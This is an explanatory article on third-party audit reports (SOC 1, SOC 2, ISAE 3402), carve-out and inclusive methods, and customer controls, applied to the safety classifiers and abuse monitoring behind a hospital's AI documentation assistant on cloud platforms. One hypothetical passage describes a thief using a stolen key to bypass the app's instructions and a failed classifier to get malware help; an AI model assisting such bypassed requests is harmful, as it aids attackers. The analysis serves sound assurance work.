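# Third-party audits of cloud AI services: what they can assure about safety controls, and what customers must control themselves

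## Service-organisation audit reports and the companies behind a cloud AI service

In a service-organisation audit report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the controls that one company runs for others. A control is a procedure or mechanism that prevents an error or a breach, or detects one in time to correct it, such as a password, a second signature on a payment or a monthly check that two sets of figures agree. Companies commission these reports because their customers can no longer watch the work they have handed over, such as payroll, insurance claims, data storage and, more recently, the running of artificial-intelligence models. The best-known reports are the American SOC 1 and SOC 2, and accountants elsewhere issue similar ones under international standards.

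The reports grew out of the audit of financial statements, and their logic is easiest to follow there.

### A payroll processor and its customers' auditors

A fictional hospital group pays its 4,000 employees through an outside payroll processor. Each month the group sends the processor a file of hours and pay rates. The processor calculates each employee's pay, withholds tax and pension contributions, pays the staff, forwards the deductions to the authorities and returns a summary, which the group uses to record its wage costs. A wrong tax table at the processor therefore puts a wrong figure in the group's accounts, and a delay can do the same. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), an edition of the international standard ISAE 3402, gives the example of a processor that forwards payroll deductions late, leaving its customer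 owing interest and penalties.

The hospital group can catch some of these errors itself, for example by recalculating a selection of payslips. This check appears in *AS 2601*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. How far such checking can go depends on who starts the transaction. *Replacing SAS 70* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) contrasts two customers of a stockbroker. One orders and records each trade, and can compare the broker's statements with those records and with independent price quotes. The other lets the broker trade at its own discretion and has nothing to compare the statements with, since every figure comes from the broker. The hospital group is somewhere between them, because it holds the hours and the rates but not the tax tables, the payroll program or the log of who changed either.

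Its auditor may therefore want evidence from inside the processor, and the obvious way to get it is to visit and test the controls. But if the processor has 500 customers, 500 audit teams will ask for the same interviews and files. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), a column from the association of information-systems auditors, treats such visits as infeasible and notes that the alternative, a lot of extra manual checking at the customer's end, is expensive.

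So the processor hires one accountant whose findings all its customers can use. Accountants call the processor a service organisation, meaning a company that runs a process or system on which other companies depend. The hospital group is a user entity, or simply a customer. The accountant the processor hires is the service auditor, and the accountant who audits the hospital group's financial statements is the user auditor. The processor gives the service auditor's report to its customers, who pass it on to their user auditors.

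The service auditor must be independent of the processor but, under AS 2601, need not be independent of each customer. The user auditor should ask about the service auditor's professional reputation. If the report seems insufficient, the user auditor may visit the service auditor, read the audit programme or request further tests. It should not cite the report as part of the basis for its own opinion on the hospital group's accounts, because the PCAOB does not allow the two auditors to divide responsibility for that audit. Bourke (2016) writes in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* that a report helps the hospital group's managers to assess a risk but does not relieve them of it either.

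### From SAS 70 to the SOC reports

In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which for many years covered both auditors in the United States. It set no criteria for the controls themselves. The provider chose which controls to put forward and the auditor evaluated only those, as Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*. Companies nonetheless came to display SAS 70 reports as evidence of security, although the reports were not designed for that purpose.

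In 2010 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board split SAS 70 in two. It kept the rules for user auditors in the auditing standards and moved the rules for service auditors to the attestation standards, which govern accountants' reports on matters other than financial statements. The board reasoned that an accountant who examines the description of a payroll system is not auditing financial statements. The rules for service auditors became Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16), effective for periods ending on or after 15 June 2011.

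It also wanted to match the international rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board began work on ISAE 3402 in March 2006 and approved it in September 2009, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2009). SSAE 16 follows ISAE 3402, which drew a good deal on SAS 70, so most service auditors expected their practice to change little, but a few of the changes mattered. Management now had to make written claims about the controls. When an auditor tested controls over a period, the opinion on the description and the design also had to cover that whole period, whereas SAS 70 had required it only for a single date. Auditors could also no longer test less because the previous year's results were good.

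ISAE 3402 builds on ISAE 3000, a broader standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, and a service auditor must comply with both. ISAE 3402 covers only controls that are likely to affect customers' financial reporting, so an accountant who reports on a supplier's quality control, for example, works under ISAE 3000 alone. The same would mostly apply to reports on controls over what an AI model tells a doctor.

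The current American standard is SSAE 18, which the AICPA issued in April 2016 for reports dated on or after 1 May 2017. Its general sections are based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Issuance of attestation standards completes clarity project* (2016). Section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, section 205 to examinations, and section 320 adds requirements for controls that are relevant to customers' financial reporting. The board published drafts in February and March 2026 that would amend all three sections. If it adopts them, the changes will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026).

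Accountants issue SOC reports under these American rules. SOC first stood for Service Organization Control, but the AICPA now uses it for the broader *System and Organization Controls*. SOC 1 is the successor to SAS 70, and the payroll processor would commission a SOC 1 report. SOC 2 was created for customers who wanted an accountant's view of how a supplier protects their data, whether or not the data affect a financial statement. Cloud computing made that need urgent. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the supplier may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). SOC 3 covers the same ground as SOC 2 in a short document for the public.

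The table draws on Bourke's article and on the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an appendix to a 2022 written statement posted on the US Labor Department's website.

| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | Controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Same as SOC 2 |
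| Yardstick for the controls | Control objectives in the supplier's own description | Trust Services Criteria, a published AICPA list | Trust Services Criteria |
| Auditor's tests and results | In Type 2 reports | In Type 2 reports | Absent |
| Readers | Supplier's management, customers, customers' auditors | Supplier's management, plus customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators who understand the system | Anyone |

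The largest difference between SOC 1 and SOC 2, in the row on yardsticks, is who sets the standard for judging controls. In a SOC 1 examination, a payroll processor writes its own control objectives, such as withholding tax at the correct rate, unless a law or an outside body prescribes them, and the service auditor judges whether they are reasonable. In a SOC 2 examination, the criteria come from outside. The supplier still influences what is tested, because the auditor assesses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its "service commitments and system requirements", and the commitments are promises the supplier has made to customers.

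Both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose the payroll processor requires a second employee to approve every change to its tax tables. In a Type 1 report, the service auditor gives an opinion on whether, on one date, that rule existed and would work if staff followed it. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether staff did follow it over a period, usually at least six months. A shorter period can be acceptable, for example when the system is new or its controls have just changed substantially. Under the PCAOB's standard, a user auditor cannot lower its assessment of risk based on a report that lacks tests of operation.

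### The parts of a Type 2 report

The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) contains the service auditor's report, management's assertion, a description of the system, and the tests of controls with their results. SOC 2 reports usually follow that order, but layouts vary because the AICPA does not prescribe a format for the description.

The service auditor's report is a letter of a few pages that ends in the opinion. It identifies the system, the period and the criteria, and states that management is responsible for describing the system and running the controls, while the auditor is responsible for giving an opinion on them. In a Type 2 report, the opinion has three parts: the description fairly presents the system, the controls were suitably designed, and the controls that the auditor tested operated effectively throughout the period. If the supplier's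 controls work only in combination with the customers' own, the auditor must also state in the letter that it has not evaluated the customers' part. If the supplier relies on suppliers of its own, the auditor must state whether the tests included them (the inclusive method) or excluded them (the carve-out method).

The next part of the report is management's assertion, a signed statement by the company that the same three things are true. In Automation Consultants (2025), the chief technology officer confirms that the company's controls operated effectively from April to October 2025, provided that customers and suppliers operated the controls the company had assumed they would. Management needs its own basis for this statement, normally from monitoring its controls during the year. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor's tests are no substitute. If the company refuses to make the statement, the auditor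 must withdraw from the engagement, or disclaim an opinion where the law forbids withdrawal.

The system description is the supplier's own account of what it does. For a payroll processor, it covers the services, the path of a transaction from the customer's file to the final summary, the records along the way, the control objectives and the controls. A SOC 2 description is organised more around technology, and KPMG lists its elements as infrastructure, software, procedures, people and data. For example, the description accompanying the SOC 2 report of ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI-based contract management, covers the year to 30 September 2024. Management writes for a broad range of customers, so it may leave out a detail that matters to only one of them, and it need not reveal enough for a reader to defeat the controls. It must not omit or distort anything relevant to the system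 within the scope of the report. That scope is a choice, so a careful customer reads the description first to check that it includes the service it buys.

The last part lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. Questioning staff is not enough; the auditor must also do other work, such as inspecting records, watching the procedure or performing it again. For a control that runs often and leaves records, the auditor usually tests a sample. If the payroll processor changed its tax tables 300 times in the year, the auditor might pick 25 changes and look for the second approval on each. A sampled change counts as a failure if its record is missing and the auditor cannot check it in some other way.

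An automated control applies the same rule each time, so the auditor may check that the program has the right rule and then focus on the controls over changes to the program.

If 2 of the 25 changes lack the approval, auditors call each one a deviation, or an exception. The service auditor must find out why they occurred and whether they undermine the control. The auditor may conclude that the control objective was still met because a second control, a monthly recalculation of the total tax withheld, would have exposed any wrong table. The auditor still reports both deviations, along with the sample size. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text explains that auditors do not filter deviations by importance because a service auditor cannot know each customer's circumstances, and a lapse that is trivial for most customers may be serious for one. For example, the hospital group's user auditor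 will want to know if both unapproved changes concerned the region where the group has its largest hospital.

### What the opinion is worth

Auditors give "reasonable" assurance in these reports. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, explains this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. It is higher than the limited assurance given by a review. The auditor examines samples and may miss fraud, and a control that worked during the period the report covers may fail afterwards.

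When the service auditor finds the description fair and the controls sound in all material respects, it gives an unqualified opinion, often called a clean opinion. A report with a clean opinion can still contain deviations like the two missing approvals, and a customer who reads only the first pages will miss them.

A qualified opinion is a favourable one with a stated exception, normally introduced by the words "except for". ISAE 3402 gives examples. In one, management claims that passwords protect the system, but the auditor finds them only on Applications A and B and not on C and D, so the description does not fairly present the system on that point. In another, a company's procedures for changing programs do not require independent approval or testing, so the control is flawed even if every employee follows them. In a third, a programming error disables the reconciliation of loan payments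 for part of the period. In a fourth, a computer error has deleted the records of the reconciliation for some months, so the auditor cannot test whether it was done.

An auditor gives an adverse opinion when it finds failures so serious and widespread that the description, design or operation of the controls does not meet the criteria. If it cannot obtain enough evidence, it may disclaim an opinion, which means giving none. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must disclaim an opinion if management will not reaffirm its statement in a signed letter, or will not confirm that it handed over all the relevant information.

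A service auditor's report gives an opinion on one system over one period, with reasons, exceptions and a list of tests. A certificate tells its reader only that a company has met a standard, and a 2010 *Journal of Accountancy* article observes that it could not convey information of this length and detail. The same article states that there was no "SAS 70 certified" status and that there would be no equivalent under SSAE 16. Except for SOC 3, the reports are restricted to certain readers, because someone who does not know the system could easily misjudge them. The AICPA has approved a logo that a company may display if it received a SOC report within the past year. The logo shows that a report exists, but the opinion in that report may be qualified.

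Software can gather evidence for a SOC 2 audit and match controls to criteria, but only a licensed accounting firm can give the opinion. *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation* (Wisnieski, 2026) makes this point in response to vendors who claim to "perform" SOC 2 audits on their own platforms. Wisnieski writes for a licensed accounting firm and has an interest in the point, but the rule itself is not in dispute.

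### The hospital group buys a documentation assistant

To reduce its doctors' typing, the same hospital group buys a documentation assistant from an application company, a firm that builds products on other firms' AI models. The assistant records the consultation and transcribes it. The application company's software adds instructions and parts of the patient's record, then sends everything as a request to a large language model. The model returns a draft of the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A model developer trained the model, and it runs on a cloud host's computers, so the patient's words travel there and back for every note. The hospital group has a contract only with the application company.

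For the hospital group, the application company is the service organisation, and the other two firms are its suppliers, which auditors call subservice organisations. The application company is in turn a customer, and its service auditor has roughly the same relationship to the host's report as the hospital group's auditor has to the payroll processor's. Firms can also combine roles. For example, a developer may host its own model, and a host may sell a finished assistant.

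The hospital group can check this service less thoroughly than its payroll. It can recalculate a payslip, but for a clinical note the only independent record is the doctor's memory of the conversation. The possible harms are also less financial. A note that omits an allergy may injure a patient without altering any figure in the accounts, and a leak of transcripts would breach patients' privacy long before it became a liability. If the hospital group bills insurers on the basis of the notes, its user auditor has some interest in them. Otherwise the people who need assurance are its clinical, security and purchasing staff, and a SOC 2 is the natural report to request. ContractPodAI's report shows that a company in the application company's position can obtain one.

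Several measures between the doctor's request and the finished note can prevent, detect or limit harmful use or harmful behaviour by the model. The hospital group's login controls who can use the assistant. The application company can instruct the model to work only on clinical notes and can remove data that the task does not need. At the host, access keys tie each request to an account, and rate limits cap how many requests that account can send. A safety classifier, a separate automated filter, may check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it is returned, and may block either. Training also makes the model likely to refuse some requests. Where a model can act, for example by writing to the patient's record, a permission system limits what it can access. Staff at the application company, the host or the developer can search logs for patterns of abuse afterwards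 and suspend accounts, and the doctor who reads the draft can still reject it. Four organisations run these measures, and the hospital group can directly observe only its own login and its own doctors.

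## Carve-out and inclusive reports: whose controls the auditor tests

Before the hospital group uses the documentation assistant with patients, it asks the application company for a SOC 2 report. The report will cover the application company's own controls, but the cloud host and the model developer run other controls. The application company must decide how its report treats these suppliers, and that decision determines whose controls the service auditor tests.

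### Which suppliers count

The application company buys from dozens of firms, including a caterer, a recruitment agency and the cloud host. In a SOC 2 examination, auditors call a supplier a subservice organisation only if its controls have to work, alongside the company's own, for the company to meet its commitments. Fieldguide treats this dependency as the only test in its guidance for auditors. In a SOC 1 examination, the test is whether the supplier's service is likely to matter to customers' financial reporting.

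A lapse in the caterer's kitchen cannot expose a transcript, so the caterer fails the test. The host passes because, if it lets a stranger read its storage, the application company breaks its promise of confidentiality, however careful the company's own staff are.

The developer is harder to classify, because its status depends on what the application company has promised. If the host runs the model on its own machines and the developer never sees a request, the application company can keep transcripts confidential whatever the developer does. The developer is then an ordinary vendor, like the firm that wrote the database software. But if the application company also promises hospitals that the assistant will block harmful requests, and relies on a safety classifier that the developer retunes every month, it needs the developer's controls to keep that promise. The developer is then a subservice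 organisation. If the company promises nothing about safety, it has no such organisation to report on, and its auditor has no reason to ask how anyone maintains the classifier.

### How the two methods work

According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, the application company can either carve out a subservice organisation or include it, and both methods go back to SAS 70. The company can also carve out some suppliers and include others.

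Under the carve-out method, the application company's description names the host and states that it stores the transcripts and runs the model. It also lists the kinds of control the application company expects of the host, which auditors call complementary subservice organisation controls. For the assistant, these might include restricting the host's staff access, deleting transcripts after 30 days and running the safety classifier on every request and answer. The description must also explain how the application company monitors the host.

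Only the application company's management signs an assertion. The auditor tests only that company's controls, so the table of results has no row for anything the host does. The auditor must disclose in the opinion letter that the description leaves out the host's controls and that the audit did not test them. The application company's own checks on the host stay in scope, however. The definition in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text includes them in the auditor's engagement and gives the example of the company reviewing an assurance report on the host. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, adds that the service auditor must judge whether these checks are appropriate.

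Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the host's relevant controls and marks which firm runs each one. The host's management signs its own assertion, which appears after the application company's. It also signs a letter of representations to the auditor. The host takes on the duties that ISAE 3402 gives any service organisation, such as having a reasonable basis for its assertion and identifying the risks to its control objectives. The auditor must be independent of both firms, according to Linford & Co, an audit firm. The auditor tests the host's controls, reports the host's deviations alongside the application company's, and states in the opinion letter that its procedures extended to the host.

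Even an inclusive report may not cover every supplier. It may include the host but carve out the developer or the host's own suppliers.

The table shows how both methods apply to the assistant if the host runs the safety classifier, the developer supplies and updates it, and the inclusive report covers the host but not the developer.

| Control | Who runs it | Carve-out: who tests it, and which report shows the result | Inclusive: who tests it, and which report shows the result |
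|---|---|---|---|
| Removing patient data that the task does not need | Application company | Application company's auditor; application company's report | Same |
| Reviewing the host's audit report every year | Application company | Application company's auditor; application company's report | Same, though less depends on it |
| Deleting transcripts after 30 days | Host | Host's auditor; host's report | Application company's auditor; application company's report |
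| Running the safety classifier on every request and answer | Host | Host's auditor, if the host's report covers the classifier; host's report | Application company's auditor; application company's report |
| Updating the classifier | Developer | Developer's auditor, if the developer's report covers this work; developer's report | Same as carve-out |
| Correcting the draft note | Hospital group's doctors | Nobody; the application company's report lists it as an assumption | Same |

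Under the carve-out method, the hospital group needs the host's report to learn whether the host deleted transcripts on time, but it may not be able to get that report. The AICPA's 2017 guide to SOC 1 restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know, among other things, how the system interacts with its customers and suppliers. The hospital group is not the host's customer, so it may have to depend on the application company's reading of the host's report.

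### The chain argument

A footnote in ISAE 3402 treats the application company's service auditor as a user auditor of the host's report, and the same relationship can recur between the host and the developer. The argument about what such a chain can prove goes like this:

1. A carve-out opinion is conditional. The auditor of the application company finds that its controls meet the criteria, provided that the host runs the controls the description assumes. The auditor has not tested whether the host does.
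2. The host's report may be conditional in the same way, on controls that the developer runs.
3. An assumed control becomes an established one only when somebody tests it, in the service that the customer actually uses and during the period in question.
4. The hospital group therefore has assurance from end to end only if every supplier in the chain has a report, each report covers the same service and period, and each one tests the controls that the previous report assumed.

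The requirement that the tests match the assumptions is the easiest to miss, because every report in the chain can be clean even if nobody tests a particular safety control. This could happen in the hospital example even if all three firms obtain Type 2 reports for the calendar year.

The application company's report carves out the host and lists the safety classifier among the controls the company assumes the host runs. The host's report covers the security and confidentiality of its platform, so its auditor tests staff access, encryption and deletion. The host has not promised its customers that it will block harmful requests, so its commitments do not require the classifier, and its description mentions only that the developer maintains the filtering software. The developer's report covers the interface through which it sells its models directly, not the copy of the classifier it ships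 to the host.

In March the developer sends out an update with a faulty threshold, and the classifier on the host's machines stops blocking anything. In June a thief uses one of the application company's access keys to ask the model for help with malicious software. The application company has instructed the model to work only on clinical notes, but the thief bypasses that instruction by sending requests straight to the host. All three auditors can still issue clean opinions without error, because none of the opinions covers the classifier. A reader could find the gap only by getting all three reports and looking for the classifier in each table of tests.

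### What monitoring and contracts add

After a carve-out, the application company still has to check that the classifier works. Linford & Co holds that a company that carves out a supplier must obtain the supplier's SOC report or other evidence and determine that the assumed controls exist and work. The company should document this review as a control of its own, which its service auditor can test. Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022), also from an audit firm, suggests checking whether the supplier's auditor gave an unqualified opinion, whether any exceptions affect the company's own service, and whether the company runs the controls that the supplier expects of its customers.

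The application company could find the gap in the example by checking each assumed control against the host's tests, none of which covers the classifier. It could then ask the host for evidence. It could also send the host a set of harmful test requests every week and record how many the classifier blocks, and the service auditor could examine that record. If the company had started sending these requests in January, it would have seen the blocks stop in March.

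If the company checks the host's report only for a clean opinion, it will approve the host every year, even if the report omits a classifier. The service auditor's test of that review would then confirm only that someone read the report on schedule, and would provide no evidence about the classifier.

Contracts also help. A clause that obliges the host to run the classifier gives the application company a claim after a failure, and a right-to-audit clause lets it check for itself. Linford & Co advises companies to consider a right-to-audit clause, preferably before they sign, when a supplier has no SOC report. It also insists that the application company remains responsible to its customers if the supplier fails. These terms give both companies a reason to be careful, but the hospital group still does not know whether the classifier was working in March.

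### Why inclusive reports are rare

An inclusive report on the application company and the host would cover in one document how the classifier is run, and Linford & Co considers inclusive reports the stronger kind. However, Schellman writes that most of its clients carve their suppliers out and that organisations rarely choose the inclusive method. This is one firm's experience, without figures, but the standard ISAE 3402 gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. It describes the inclusive method as generally feasible only if the two firms are related or their contract provides for it.

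A large host has little reason to agree to such a contract. If 500 application companies each wanted an inclusive report, 500 auditors would ask to test the same host, the same problem that led the payroll processor to commission a single report. The host would also have to sign hundreds of assertions, and its deviations would appear in other companies' reports. It is far cheaper for the host to hand out its own SOC report.

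Linford & Co describes a fintech start-up that wanted an inclusive report. Its cloud provider did not support testing by third parties, and the provider's SOC report was too general to rely on. The start-up had to switch to the carve-out method partway through and strengthen its own monitoring. The firm adds that most smaller companies have to carve providers out because they lack the leverage to demand evidence from them.

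Under ISAE 3402, a company's inability to arrange access to a supplier may justify changing from the inclusive method to a carve-out. A request to drop a control objective because the auditor is likely to modify the opinion is not justified.

According to Schellman, companies that do choose the inclusive method usually have a smaller supplier with no report of its own. For the application company, that supplier might be a specialist firm that provides a safety filter, but is unlikely to be a global cloud host.

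Not every examination allows a company to carve out its suppliers. The AICPA's cybersecurity risk management examination covers a company's whole security programme. According to a comparison table posted by the US Department of Labor (2022), management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that third parties perform, and has to describe them all. An examination of AI safety controls could adopt the same rule, but the companies would then need more cooperation from hosts and developers than the start-up could get from its provider.

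### One model, several sellers

In the hospital example, it is clear which firm runs the classifier. This can be hard to tell for commercial AI services, because developers often sell the same model through their own interface and through a cloud marketplace, where one account gives access to models from many developers. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

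Anthropic attaches extra rules to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* includes three generally available models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. The rules apply on every platform that offers the models.

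Different firms do this work on different platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the host does the monitoring. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock refuses a customer's requests to the Fable models until the customer changes a setting to let AWS keep requests and answers for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them. AWS reviews the content because the developer makes human review a condition of access, but it does not pass the content on to the developer. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies that staff may review traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS may also ask an account holder to explain suspicious use, and may suspend the account.

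Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, works the other way round for Claude. The computers are in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but according to Microsoft's announcement, Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, reports from Microsoft's documentation that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, so a customer's data can leave Azure.

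| | Bought from Anthropic | Bought through Amazon Bedrock | Bought through Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, on Azure |
| Filters requests and answers as they pass | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers apply, but the operator is unclear | Anthropic |
| Reviews flagged content | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Acts against accounts | Anthropic | AWS; Anthropic's part is unclear | Anthropic; Microsoft's part is unclear |

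If the application company moved the assistant from Bedrock to Foundry, the doctors would be using the same model, but the company would need a report on a different firm's controls. On Bedrock, AWS runs the controls on stored transcripts and flagged content. On Foundry, a SOC 2 report on Microsoft's cloud would cover the buildings, computers and login system, but Anthropic's staff would review the flagged content. Anthropic is then a subservice organisation under the test of control dependency, even though Microsoft sends the invoice.

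The division of work also varies between models in the same marketplace. AWS keeps all traffic to the Fable models, only the traffic flagged by a classifier for most OpenAI models, and nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. On Foundry, Microsoft filters requests and answers for what it calls Azure Direct Models, and its staff look for patterns of abuse. A SOC 2 report on a whole marketplace is therefore of limited use to a hospital unless the description makes clear which arrangement applies to the model behind the hospital's assistant.

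Anthropic states that its real-time safety classifiers and its enforcement systems apply to all traffic to these models, and AWS states that it does not share content with the developer. Both can be true if the classifiers run inside AWS's systems and AWS acts on the results. But neither firm states who operates the classifiers there, who updates them or who would notice if one stopped working. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its head of security, comes closest to an answer. It reports that AWS's testers worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections, and that a request which triggers them goes to an older model instead. Both firms therefore helped to build the filter, but the post does not state which of them maintains it.

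It is also unclear how Anthropic can enforce its rules against a Bedrock account if it never sees the account's content. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS might share classifier metrics with developers. The European edition from November does not say this. Neither firm explains whether a customer banned by Anthropic could open an AWS account and carry on. Little is published about data retention on Foundry. A reply on Microsoft Learn, the company's support forum, concludes that the documentation for Claude does not clearly state what Anthropic keeps. A forum reply is weak evidence, but a customer's compliance staff would face the same question. Anthropic confirms that its rules apply on Google's cloud but does not specify which of the two companies reviews flagged content.

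AWS's wording would also matter to an auditor. AWS says that Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection and that AWS "may suspend" access. It thereby reserves a right but promises the customer nothing, and a SOC 2 auditor asks whether a company has met its commitments. The wording is partly explained by the fact that abuse monitoring protects people other than the customer, so a host is likely to write it into its terms as something customers must accept. The host in the example, which had promised nothing about harmful requests, may therefore be fairly typical. AWS is firmer about the Fable models, stating that it will retain all traffic for automated abuse detection.

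The arrangement on Bedrock has also changed quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers to let AWS share their data with the developer. Securosis, a security research firm, complained in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* (2026) that AWS said the data left AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said that on Bedrock it stayed in the customer's AWS environment. By November, AWS had taken over the review and described the old setting as a legacy option under which AWS shares nothing. A Type 2 report for 2026 would have to describe both arrangements, since ISAE 3402 requires the description to include relevant changes during the period. The auditor would also need evidence from each part of the year.

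The monitoring work may soon move again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a scheme for customers who cannot let another firm keep their data. The customer will be able to store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems will search the data for misuse, and any warning will go to the customer's staff. Anthropic intends the scheme to work the same way for direct and cloud customers. If the application company joined, its employees would decide what to do about a warning that someone had stolen an access key, and neither Anthropic's auditor nor the host's would test whether they opened it.

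## Complementary user controls: what the report assumes the customer does

Suppliers often design a service assuming that the customer will do part of the work, such as acting on a warning about a stolen access key. Accountants call the customer's part complementary user entity controls, or customer controls for short. *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, a practitioners' guide, quotes the definition from the American auditing standard AU-C 402. Under this definition, customer controls are those that the supplier's management assumes, when it designs the service, customers will run. If such a control is necessary to achieve the objectives in management's description of the system, the description must identify it.

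### The conditional opinion

One objective is that the payroll processor pays only real employees of the hospital group, at approved rates. The processor runs one set of controls and assumes that the group runs another. The processor's management claims that the two sets together give reasonable assurance that the objective is met.

The service auditor tests whether the provider's controls operated, and judges whether they would achieve the control objective if the customer's controls operated too. The auditor does not test the customer's controls, because they are carried out in the customer's offices. The opinion therefore gives reasonable assurance that the objective was achieved only on the condition that the customer's controls operated, and the customer has to supply the evidence that they did.

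If meeting a control objective depends on customers, the PCAOB's AS 2601 requires the auditor's opinion to include the condition that "user organizations applied the controls contemplated in the design" of the supplier's controls. If a supplier's control cannot operate effectively without the customer, the auditor must also say so in the description of its tests.

A missing customer control does not prove that O failed, since perhaps nobody tried to add a false employee that year. But the reader no longer has the evidence for O and must look for it elsewhere. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study page for accounting candidates, goes too far when it concludes that the objective is then not met. A companion page, *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, says more carefully that the objective may not be achieved.

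### A correct calculation of a false salary

Both study pages use payroll as their example. The processor can calculate pay accurately, but the customer must approve changes to the staff records, limit who can submit them, and review the pay register before employees are paid. The register lists each employee's gross pay, deductions and net pay for the month.

Suppose in May a clerk in the hospital group's personnel office adds a fictitious nurse to the payroll, with a salary of $3,000 a month and the clerk's own bank account. The processor's system confirms that the clerk's login is valid, applies the right tax table and pays on time. If the service auditor samples this change, it will find that the change was made with a valid login and record no deviation.

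Two customer controls could stop the fraud. A second employee who approves each change would ask for the nurse's signed contract. If that approval fails, a manager could compare the register with the staff list and find 4,001 names instead of 4,000, provided the clerk cannot also edit the staff list. If the group runs neither control, it loses $3,000 a month while the processor's report remains clean. The report would still be correct, because the processor cannot know who works on the wards.

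### Which duties count as customer controls

Suppliers ask many things of their customers in contracts, manuals, security bulletins and audit reports. Such a request is a customer control only if the supplier could not achieve its objective, or in a SOC 2 report meet its service commitment, if the customer did not comply.

| What the processor asks of the hospital group | Could the processor achieve its objective without it? | What it is |
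|---|---|---|
| Approve changes to staff records | No, because the processor cannot tell a real nurse from an invented one | Customer control |
| Review the pay register before release | Not if the objective is to pay the right people; yes if it is only to calculate correctly | Depends on the objective |
| Pay the processor's invoice within 30 days | Yes, the payslips are right whether or not the group pays on time | Contract term |
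| Keep wage records for as long as the law requires | Yes, this is the group's own duty to the authorities | General responsibility |
| Read the processor's security bulletins | Yes, the processor's controls do not depend on it | Security advice |

The row on the pay register shows that the answer depends on how the processor words its objective. If the processor promises that only authorised people can enter the group's payroll account, it needs the group to protect its passwords and report staff who leave, so both belong on the list of customer controls. If it promises only that nobody can enter without a valid login, it can keep that promise even when a thief uses a stolen one. The report then leaves out the risk of stolen logins, but the group still bears it.

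A supplier can also state a broad control objective but leave the customer responsible for meeting it. "Customers are responsible for ensuring that all payments are correct" is worded like a customer control but makes the customer responsible for the whole objective. The service auditor has some grounds to object, because AS 2601 requires control objectives to be reasonable and consistent with the supplier's contracts. Vague wording is harder to challenge. The hospital group can't easily check whether it "maintains appropriate access controls", but it can check whether it removes a leaver's login within one working day.

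In both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, the list of customer controls belongs in the system description. Management's assertion also depends on these controls, as in Automation Consultants' report. The table of tests does not include them, so a reader who turns straight to the results will not find them.

For Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025), the accounting firm CBIZ CPAs reviewed 193 reports and found an average of 12.5 customer controls in each. SOC 1 reports averaged 14.7 and SOC 2 reports 8.9, a difference Marcum attributes to the role of SOC 1 in financial audits. The article notes that the AICPA's SOC 2 guide allows reports with no customer controls, but finds it hard to imagine a modern service in which customers have nothing to do, and advises readers to ask questions about an empty list. A supplier with an empty list may do everything itself or may have promised very little.

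### What the user auditor must check

In a financial audit, checking the customer's part is somebody's job. The hospital group's user auditor works under the international standard ISA 402, under AU-C 402 for American companies outside the PCAOB's remit, or under AS 2601 for listed ones. CPA Canada's *FAQ for Auditors* (2024) explains the Canadian version of ISA 402. For the hospital group, its requirements amount to these steps:

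1. The auditor learns how the group uses the processor: which transactions it handles, how large they are, what the contract provides, and how far the group can direct or monitor the work.
2. It identifies the group's own controls over the service, judges their design and confirms that they exist. Like the service auditor, it cannot rely on questioning staff alone. It must do this even if it does not plan to test whether the controls worked all year.
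3. It considers whether the service auditor is competent and independent, and whether the report covers the right period and the relevant risks.
4. It goes through the list of customer controls and decides which are relevant. If the group pays everyone by bank transfer, a control over printed cheques is not, and the auditor may record why.
5. It finds out whether the group has designed and put in place the relevant ones.
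6. If it wants to rely on the processor's controls having worked, it must also test whether the group's matching controls worked. For the approval of changes to staff records, it would test a sample.

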